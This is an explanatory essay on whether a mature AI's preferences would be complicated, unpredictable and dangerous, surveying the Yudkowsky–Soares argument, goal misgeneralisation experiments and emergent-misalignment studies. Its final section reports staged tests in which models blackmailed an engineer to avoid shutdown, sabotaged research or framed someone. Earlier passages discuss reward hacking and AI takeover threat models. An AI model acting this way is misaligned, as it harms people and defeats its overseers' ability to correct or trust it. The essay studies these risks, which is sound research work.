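# Would a Mature AI's Preferences Be Complicated and Unpredictable, and Would That Alone Make It Dangerous?

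## What is the claim, and what are its parts?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively a co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. Much of their case depends on a forecast of what such an AI would want. In the fourth chapter they write that a mature AI's preferences would be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned" with human ones, however its makers trained it. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats that sentence as the crux of the book and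 complains that the chapter barely justifies it.

In this discussion, a preference is a stable tendency to steer towards some outcomes over others, whether or not the system has feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" in the same sense, as Jakub Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). The chess program Stockfish "wants" to win in this sense because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. A mature AI is far more capable than people, has had time to reflect on its own goals, and has wide power to act on them. The forecast is about such systems, and the chatbots of 2025 are relevant to it only as evidence.

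### Why nobody writes the goals in

An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Developers of modern AI start with a neural network, a web of simple connected units in which a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers feed the network examples and, when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved performance, moves the weight a little in that direction, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

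A chatbot is trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, which teaches it grammar, facts and a good deal about how people think. In post-training, developers give it good answers to imitate and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human ratings, or from an automatic check where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and coding.

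Engineers choose the examples and the scoring rule, but they never type in a goal. The code they write is readable, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page of the book's online supplement, that this code adjusts the numbers, and that the AI is the numbers, not the code.

Moreover, the score depends on what the model does, not why. Suppose one model steers towards helping the user and another towards getting a cheerful reply. In training, these goals nearly always lead to the same behavior, so both models score well. Yudkowsky and Soares use the cheerful reply as an example of a goal that training might happen to produce. They add that a smarter AI with such a goal would invent interactions it liked better than any cheerful user, much as humans, who evolved a taste for sugar, invented sucralose.

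People disagree about how much influence this leaves the makers. The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He reads the argument as requiring that training reveal almost nothing about what an AI will later want, and he doubts that training reveals so little.

### Goals and intelligence

Philosophers separate final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with something else. For a student who wants a degree in order to become a doctor, the degree is an instrumental goal. The distinction matters because a mind could be brilliant at choosing instrumental goals and still have an absurd final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only final goal is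 to calculate digits of pi.

Bostrom calls the general point the orthogonality thesis, which is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. There are minor exceptions. A very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a system with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also argues that the thesis holds even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a system that is excellent at planning might lack the faculty needed to understand those facts.

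The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. A footnote in Bostrom's paper says the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be easy in practice. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and then conclude that alignment is extremely unlikely, which is a much stronger claim. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, also objects to a stronger, practical version. He argues that if knowledge and goals were unrelated in practice, one could no longer see education as a means of moral improvement. He may be right, but that would not refute the claim about what is possible. The thesis denies that a sufficiently clever AI would have to be kind, but it doesn't establish how likely the AI is to have any particular goal.

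It also doesn't make an AI's behaviour unpredictable. Bostrom lists three ways to predict it. The designers might succeed in giving the AI the goal they chose, an AI copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives, and agents with many different final goals might have reason to take the same intermediate steps.

### Four claims that travel together

The sentence from the fourth chapter contains three claims: that a mature AI's preferences will be complicated, that nobody will be able to forecast them in practice, and that they will not match human preferences. The book's title adds a fourth, that the result will be a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. Any of the first three claims could be true and the next one false.

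Complexity is a matter of how long a full description of the preferences would have to be. Unpredictability is a matter of what somebody can know in advance. All four combinations occur:

| | Predictable in practice | Unpredictable in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A chess engine's goal of winning | The result of a lottery draw |
| Complicated | An old friend's tastes | Human tastes, for an observer guessing before humans evolved |

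Preferences can be complicated without being unpredictable. A full account of a friend's tastes in food, films and company would fill a book, yet people choose birthday presents for their friends fairly well by extrapolating from years of acquaintance. A lottery result takes one line to write down, but no amount of experience helps predict it. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to its views, doubts that anyone could have guessed in advance that humans would prefer their ice cream frozen and enjoy slapstick.

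An AI with complicated, strange drives might still be predictable enough. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), offers image classifiers as a partial comparison. They sort pictures differently from people, and doctored images that would fool no human can fool them, but they are reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike those in their training. Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the AI company Anthropic after writing the essay, thinks AIs with alien motives might be similar. Whether they would be depends largely on how closely a mature AI resembles the younger systems people had a chance to watch, since people would be predicting its behavior from theirs.

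The step from "unpredictable" to "unlike ours" fails for a different reason. Being unable to predict what an AI will want is not, by itself, a reason to think it will want something other than what people want. "Vanishingly unlikely to be aligned" is a confident prediction, though it is compatible with "practically impossible to predict", as *IABIED Book Review* shows with a lottery. A player who has no idea which number will come up can still be almost certain of losing. That confidence comes from knowing how many tickets there are and that the draw is fair, not from ignorance of the winning number. Yudkowsky and Soares need comparable knowledge about AI goals.

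The last step, from mismatch to catastrophe, is open to the objection that a mismatch can be small. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* grants that humans ended up with a slightly odd relation to sugar, eating ice cream where one might have expected berries, but objects that this is far from an extremely bizarre preference. By analogy, an AI's preferences might be only slightly off. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in another page of their supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that even a small miss can be ruinous once the AI is powerful enough to get exactly what it wants. They illustrate this with an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They do not expect this to happen, and the example shows only that a small difference in values can make a large difference in outcome, not that it usually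 does.

A goal also doesn't have to be complicated to be dangerous. The AIs in Bostrom's examples have goals so simple that a child could state them, and he still thought such an AI could be dangerous.

### How a goal can bear on people

An AI may have a goal that is opposed to people, meaning a goal to harm, kill or control them. For example, an army might train a system to wipe out an enemy population, and the system might keep this as a final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on AIs having opposed goals. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass at a construction site, where the builders have no malice toward the plants.

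The builders are indifferent, and an indifferent goal gives human survival and freedom no weight either way. Some indifferent goals conflict with human needs. An AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer, another power station and the land to put them on, and people need land and power too. Other indifferent goals are harmless. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the first trillion digits once, on the machine it already has, is just as indifferent to people. If its makers wanted a medical researcher, it is also just as clearly misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones they intended, but it is not a threat to anyone.

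That leaves favourable goals, such as the goal that people stay alive and remain free to run their own lives. Fewer goals belong in this category than its name suggests, because an AI can value people in the wrong way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that alters humanity to suit its own taste and then preserves the result, one that grants every wish without safeguards until somebody wishes for the end of the world, and one that counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms. The first of these belongs with the opposed goals, because controlling people is part of what it wants, even though it doesn't hate them.

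The phrase "not aligned with our own" covers the army's system, both pi calculators and the nematode paradise, so someone who accepts the book's forecast in full still doesn't know which of these to expect.

### What would carry the argument to danger

Three further premises could close the gap, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold all of them.

One part of the claim is that favourable goals make up a small share of the goals an AI is likely to have. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be very bad for humanity, and that it is a fallacy to give good and bad outcomes equal odds merely because nobody knows the details. MIRI is right about the fallacy, but inferring that most likely goals are bad because most possible goals are bad is what philosophers call a counting argument, and it needs its own defence. Unpredictability matters less directly than the book's phrasing suggests. If developers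 could forecast the goals that each training method would produce, they could choose methods that gave favourable ones. Without such forecasts, they can't increase the share of favourable goals in this way.

Another premise, called instrumental convergence, is that the same dangerous means are useful for most goals. An AI with almost any ambitious aim could use more resources and more control, so MIRI holds that one can predict a struggle over both without knowing the aim. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives but denies that doom follows, because an AI might also have firm dispositions about its own actions. It could want strange things and still reliably refuse to seize power to get them. Carlsmith concedes that such an AI might find a route its scruples don't cover, and that the stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict how its scruples will apply in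 a new situation.

The remaining premise is that the AI has the power to succeed. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would hinder such an AI, as would constant monitoring by cheaper models, and billions of other capable AI agents may exist by then. The definition of a mature AI settles part of this dispute, since it includes already having wide power to act, but it leaves open whether a misaligned system would ever get that far.

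The chance of catastrophe by this route is then the product of three numbers: the chance that the goal is not favourable, the chance that an AI with such a goal tries to take what people need, and the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If, for illustration, the first is 99 per cent and the other two are 50 per cent each, the result is about 25 per cent, which is an appalling risk but far from certainty. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in aggressively. For three equal factors to give 90 per cent, each has to be about 97 per cent, and higher still if there is any doubt that someone will build such an AI.

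## Why might an advanced AI's preferences be complicated and hard to foresee?

To forecast what a mature AI will want, people have to start from what its developers know, mainly the training examples and the scoring rule, and reason forward to a system that nobody has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares think this reasoning can fail in several places. They deny that there will be any simple relationship between what developers imagine they are asking for, what the AI is actually trained to do, which motives it develops, and how it acts on those motives once it has more power. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) singles out the passage containing this claim for attack.

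An advanced AI's preferences could be hard to predict because many different inner drives fit the same training record. Even someone who had identified the drives would have to predict what the AI would do with options it never had in training. And an AI that can change itself will use its current preferences to choose its future ones, so an early quirk could grow.

### Many drives fit the same record

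A chatbot that wants to help and one that only wants cheerful replies can get the same training score, and a single AI may well have several such motives. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a robot trained to paint a barn red would end up with a bundle of preferences, perhaps for smooth arm movements, approving looks and bright colours.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created this kind of ambiguity in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin. The researchers trained an AI agent on many different computer-generated levels but always put the coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent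 still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them for a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. An agent could also score poorly because it is incompetent, so one formal definition compares two explanations of the path it takes. The first is that the agent has a goal, with the probability of the path averaged over all the goals it might have. The second is that the agent follows a fixed rule without any goal, with the probability averaged over the possible rules. A case counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent scores poorly and its path is more probable under the first explanation. In a grid world small enough to calculate these averages, an agent that reliably walked to where its target used to be was classed as goal-directed with probability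 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed.

The coin agent still picked up many coins because running right often led it into them. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the altered levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the small difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59 per cent figure could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin and often failing.

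When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became far more likely to go for it, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent seek it anywhere. The agent learned the goal its designers wanted, even though some contorted rule could also have fitted the altered levels and left it running past coins elsewhere. This is some reason to think that training favours natural goals over contorted ones once the examples distinguish between them.

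But the designers knew to vary the coin's position, and it is hard to guess how much variation a task needs. In a maze game, researchers first trained an agent with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around that corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The reward did not favour colour over shape, so the researchers had to run the test to find out which one the agent would follow.

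Even in a toy game, the coin agent had more than one goal. Its training method uses two components, an "actor" that picks the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward to expect. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible there made no discernible difference. Its estimate peaked just before the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right.

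These goals are wrong but not bizarre. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour stand-ins that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they come up more often than the reward does, which gives developers an idea of where to look. For chatbots, an obvious candidate is whatever makes users press the thumbs-up button, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. Developers can separate this from real help by using examples in which honest help annoys the user, much as the researchers separated the coin from the wall. But they have to think of the difference first and then score the examples correctly.

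### Options that training never contained

In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

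Yudkowsky and Soares tell much the same story about people and sugar. Early mammals had to eat long before they could understand nutrition, and natural selection could produce genes that linked a sweet taste to pleasure far more easily than genes for a concept of healthy food. While sugar was scarce, the taste for it helped animals survive and reproduce. Much later, humans with factories and knowledge of chemistry made ice cream, which is sweeter and fattier than almost anything their ancestors ate. They also made sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy, and contraceptives, which separate sex from reproduction.

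The two authors draw two conclusions from this. The first is that a process can select relentlessly for one result, here the spread of genes, and still produce minds that want other things, which accompanied that result only in the old conditions. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference in the training environment became a big one when people gained better technology. The second is that the resulting preferences are hard to foresee. An alien biologist who knew that humans needed fat, sugar and salt might have predicted that they would love raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but would have had no particular reason to think of ice cream.

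The analogy doesn't require AIs to have human-like tastes, and a single case can't establish how often such splits occur or how wide they tend to be. In humans, though, the split is wide. Sperm and egg banks offer people a chance to have hundreds of offspring, but few people are eager to use them this way. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll in which a "superbeing" offered, for one dollar, to give one of the respondent's chromosomes to each of a million children whom other people would bear and raise. Measured in genes, that equals about 21,739 children of one's own, yet 49 per cent of the more than 1,500 respondents refused. They caution against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were not a representative sample and some may have refused because they distrusted the superbeing.

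Critics have disputed the examples. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that the supposed target of evolution was reproduction, not calories. Where food is plentiful, too much sugar makes people obese and less fertile, so a calorie-free sweetener such as sucralose brings them back towards the target. That is a fair objection to the sucralose example, but it doesn't apply to contraception. Falk Lieder, in a comment on Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, argues that ice cream, sucralose and contraception were all predictable, because each triggers a mechanism that evolved to detect progress towards a useful subgoal.

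*And it was surprisingly good* describes a blogger serving the bear fat, rendered and with honey and salt flakes, to about ten people at a writers' gathering. All six who filled in a survey rated it at least 7 out of 10. Two preferred it to ice cream, three preferred ice cream and one rated them equal. Yudkowsky replied that it was not a popular supermarket treat. One commenter thought people could have predicted this too with a little more work, since cows are easier to farm than bears and cream is easier to digest than pure fat. Others suspected that this reasoning relied on hindsight.

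Much of this disagreement is about how detailed a forecast has to be. It was possible to predict that humans would like sweet, fatty food, but probably not that they would mass-produce ice cream. People don't need to predict an AI's preferences in that much detail, but they do need to know whether it would leave them alive and free. The ice cream example doesn't show whether that is more like the easy forecast or the hard one.

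AIs also may not go through an upgrade as abrupt as the human one. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human ratings, argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a drastic jump from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes smarter. Humans went from scarce honey to supermarkets too fast for natural selection to adjust their tastes, but developers can retrain a model whenever it gains a new ability.

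Retraining helps only with situations that developers can anticipate or observe. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, asks what an AI would think of an uploaded human mind that has edited itself to want nothing but endless accounting work. Almost no training example is relevant to such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives was relevant to condoms. The most important new situation may be a real opportunity to overpower humanity. Developers can stage a fake one, but Harms warns that AIs become harder to fool as they become smarter. The retraining Christiano describes therefore greatly narrows the gap between training and use, but doesn't close it where a mistake would do the most harm.

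### Upbringing and breeding

Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, think natural selection is a poor guide to gradient descent. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. On their account, natural selection resembles training an algorithm that then trains a network, so it would not be surprising if the network had unexpected quirks. The closer parallel to gradient descent is learning within a lifetime, which also works directly on the connections that determine behaviour. If a child grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral, one can predict with high reliability that the child will think so too. The researcher Quintin Pope had made the point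 about genomes earlier, in *My objections to we're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs from evolution, but they think the difference makes matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. That is too small to encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, and our ancestors had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to work that out case by case. Making people actually care about honesty was a compact solution. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns, so it is under much less pressure to find the compact solution, and an AI could learn to sound like a friend in every conversation without caring about the person it is talking to.

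This is a good reason to doubt that AIs will become honest in the way that humans did. It doesn't make natural selection good evidence that training goes wrong, because finer control must help developers get the behaviour they reward. But when two motives produce the same behaviour in training, finer control doesn't determine which one the AI learns. For example, gradient descent adjusted every weight in the coin agent, and the agent still ran past the coin.

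The lending example has its own weakness. People can predict how a child will turn out because they have watched many children with very similar brains grow up in many cultures. Developers have no comparable record for a new kind of AI, although they are building one with each generation of models.

Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because breeders, like developers and unlike nature, choose what to select for. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction) would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme at each stage, he thinks it would plausibly fail only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

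Dogs are the closest thing we have to a test of whether selecting on behaviour can produce a chosen temperament. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* lists some of the changes since wolves: smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. So breeders could get the temperament they selected for without being able to read or write a genome.

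Breeders also get traits they did not choose, such as the breathing trouble that comes with a bulldog's flat face. And a temperament that suits a pet might not suit a ruler. The same essay describes imaginary superintelligent dogs who love their owners and therefore replace humanity with better ones, who have more time to play. But it argues that breeders would have many generations in which to notice and correct such tendencies. Christiano claims only that breeding suggests a "different and much more tentative conclusion" than natural selection does. If he is right, failure could still come, but later than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and friendly AIs of intermediate ability may be there to help.

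Another advantage developers have over breeders is that they choose billions of training examples, most of them written by people. Carlsmith argues that to predict human text, a model has to grasp human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in its development. It could understand these concepts without caring about them, but learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not attach a desire to the concept of genetic fitness, because the genome contained no such concept.

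In the supplement's page on human training data, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that such data make hitting the target astronomically more likely, but say the chance is still astronomically small. Elsewhere they remark that one can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. This shows that understanding does not guarantee motivation, which Carlsmith had already granted, but it doesn't support the claim that the chance is astronomically small. To support that claim, they would need some measure of how likely training is to produce each possible motive, and neither this remark nor the ice cream example provides one.

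Harms gives a narrower and better reply. He agrees that human designers' foresight is an important difference from evolution and a source of some hope, but he doubts that the companies are using it. He does not see them crafting their data with later circumstances in mind, and he notes that many layers of indirection separate a human rating from what is good. He writes that an AI trained on slaveholders' ratings would have learned to argue for slavery.

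### An AI that revises itself

A mature AI's drives could change as well as its circumstances. People revise what they want, sometimes after an argument or a novel, and an AI could do so far more thoroughly by altering its own workings. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would judge any proposed repair to its goals by the preferences it already has, so it might not repair them even if it noticed that they differ from what its makers meant.

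They contrast unintended preferences with factual errors. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs, so an AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments has a reason to improve its predictions. But when an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall reflects on that desire, it sees that the desire leads to enormous cheesecakes, which by its own standards counts in the desire's favour. Learning that its makers intended something else may not change what it wants, just as learning about natural selection doesn't lead most men to donate to sperm banks.

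Yudkowsky and Soares use curiosity as their main example of why small differences should grow. Imagine two AIs that both have an impulse to explore. One likes the impulse and keeps it. The other regards it as a crude rule of thumb and replaces it with explicit calculations of what each piece of information is worth. An observer would have had trouble telling the two apart before they began to edit themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they know several people who trace their adult outlook to a particular thought they had at five, six or seven, and who doubt they would have had it on another day.

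Whether a small difference grows depends on how the AI settles conflicts between its drives. Suppose an AI has two incompatible drives whose strengths are in the ratio 51 to 49. If it keeps the stronger drive and deletes the weaker, a tiny accident of training that reversed the ratio would permanently reverse which drive it acts on. If it divides its effort between the drives in proportion to their strength, the same accident would change each drive's share by two percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares have good grounds for saying that the first kind of process could occur, but childhood anecdotes are weak evidence that it would.

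Bostrom observes that an agent also has an instrumental reason to resist drift in its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or one that might have the final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. But an AI with one clear goal would mostly leave that goal unchanged, so a forecaster who had identified it early would not be surprised later.

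Reflection therefore makes AIs harder to predict mainly when their drives conflict or they dislike some of the drives they have. It isn't always bad for people, because current preferences guide future ones in an AI that is already kind and glad of it, just as they do in one that likes cheesecakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would be liable to remove any traces of kindness that developers managed to instill, because it probably wouldn't have the emotional make-up that leads humans to cherish them. That is a further guess about what training produces, and it doesn't follow from reflection alone.

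### Would the preferences be complicated at all?

When an AI's goal emerges from training, how easy the goal is to write down matters less than how easy it is to learn from the examples. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values, which might suggest that a misaligned AI would have a simple goal. But his remark best fits a world in which engineers write goals in, since a programmer can write a test for correct digits of pi but doesn't know how to write one for kindness. Some unintended goals, such as "go right", are also easy to learn from examples.

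Researchers have at least two other pictures of what training on rewards produces. In one of them, the AI comes to want the reward itself, that is, the high score or the good rating. This is also a simple goal, at least to state. In the other, training leaves behind many separate habits, each suited to the situations that called it forth, with no single aim behind them. The three pictures lead to different predictions:

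| What the AI has | When it expects people to score its work | When it is sure that nobody is scoring | When it gains great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple goal unrelated to the task | Does well, if it sees that low scores would cost it influence | Turns to its own goal where it safely can | Pursues that goal on a vast scale |
| A desire for reward | Does whatever scores well, including tricks | Has little reason to make an effort | Takes over the scoring and guards it |
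| Many context-bound habits | Does what worked in similar cases | Does much the same | Acts on whichever habits the new situation happens to trigger |

Christiano doubts that reward-seeking is the usual result, agreeing with Yudkowsky that an AI trained to maximise a reward does not generally end up with that as its inner motive. The essay on selective breeding gives the example of dogs, which adapted to the homes and farms where people kept them but acquired no general wish to spread their genes. Christiano adds that once an AI is capable enough, a very wide range of motives would lead it to score well in training, because scoring well helps it keep its influence over the world. From then on, a good training record is weaker evidence of which motive the AI has, which complicates every row of the table.

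Both critics and defenders of the book support the habits picture. The essay on selective breeding, which rejects the book's analogy with evolution, argues that models learn behaviours suited to the particular scenarios they met in training. Harms, who defends the analogy, lists behaviours that training may have turned into ends in themselves, including being polite, solving mathematical problems, refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and ending a response with a question. Yudkowsky and Soares make what they call a wild guess about the language models of 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. They suspect that it consists mostly of a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns that overlap and interact, because it has 126 layers and can perform only about 500 steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. In August 2025, they wrote that newer models already seemed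 less shallow.

If training does produce a bundle of habits, an AI fresh from training will have complicated preferences, and forecasts of its behavior should work well near the training examples and badly far from them. Forecasts should therefore be more reliable for everyday chatbot use than for a system with unprecedented power. The preferences might not stay complicated as the AI matures. Bostrom notes that an agent has reason to discard part of its goals if that part takes a lot of resources to store and hardly ever makes a difference, so reflection might leave something much simpler than training did. Or the AI might endorse its own complicated preferences, as most people endorse theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the final goals to be strange and complicated, but even if the goals turned out to be simple, their argument for unpredictability would still hold, because nobody would know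 in advance which simple goal would emerge.

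## How well can researchers predict what today's models will prefer?

Developers often retrain language models and measure what changed, so by late 2026 there is a long record of what people expected training to do and what it did. If researchers could reliably predict how a batch of examples will affect a model's preferences, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to explain why the same skill should fail for a mature AI. The book's forecast looks more plausible if researchers often guess wrong even about chatbots, which they can test as often as they like. The record contains both successful and failed predictions. It also raises the more basic question of whether today's models have preferences stable enough to predict.

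### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known surprise came when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, giving the finished model a short extra course of training on a narrow set of examples. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply whose code had security holes. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that Betley's group discovered it by accident and that existing accounts of language-model training do not explain it.

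The effect appeared again when *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, which did worse on all six tests. Misconduct rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, by 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by 13.4 on a general alignment test.

Narrow training on subjects other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* produced the effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained narrowly on medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned replies to prompts outside those fields in 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues also cite a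 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model misbehaved more broadly after reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat on its tasks.

Harmless training data can also make a model misaligned, which is hard to explain by supposing that a model trained on bad conduct comes to act like a bad character in general. *Position* (2026), a position paper on misalignment research, reports fine-tuning models on aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. The aesthetic training led to misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent replies (5.88 per cent), and the scatological training in 47 of 1,039 (4.52 per cent). Other researchers had found 4.01 per cent after training on deliberately misaligned code. Li and colleagues quote a line from a similar dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the assistant admits to a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos, and few forecasters would have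 seen that as a safety problem.

Li and colleagues then showed that researchers could have foreseen part of the effect. Before any fine-tuning, they gave a model the prompts from its future training data and 822 ordinary chatbot prompts, and recorded the network's internal activity. They measured how far the activity for each chatbot prompt was from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt had been to the training data, the more evil the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering and 0 no relation. This figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer of the network that gave the best correlation. The result is still substantial.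 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

This helps predict where trouble will appear when a dataset is already known to cause it, but is less useful for predicting whether an untried dataset will cause trouble, or how much. Reformatting the training data without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code, weakened the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets and found large differences in susceptibility, with no clear relation to model size. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ considerably in which behaviours had changed.

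Researchers have also misjudged how misaligned models can be repaired. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to repair misaligned models almost immediately, but the effect turned out to depend largely on the length of the replies in the data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

Predictions can go wrong in a more worrying way when training data mixes good and bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed in various proportions with helpful, honest and harmless replies. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, appeared aligned on standard tests at every proportion. But when the researchers began the conversation with a coding-related instruction, the misalignment came back, and there was more of it when the mixture had contained more insecure code. GPT-4o and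 GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. A developer who relied on the standard tests would have concluded that the good data had solved the problem, when it had only confined it to conversations that resembled the bad examples.

### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

Training can also generalize in ways that developers want. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and models from across the industry sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training, the vast majority of which was ordinary chats. That was enough for a chatbot, but in the dilemmas Claude was acting as an agent with tools. The researchers think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on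 what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs in stories behave. In one of the tests, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

Researchers compared several fixes for misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured each fix by the model's average rate of misconduct across three staged scenarios, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

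| Extra training | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens (word fragments) of an AI declining very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with the AI also explaining its values | About 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

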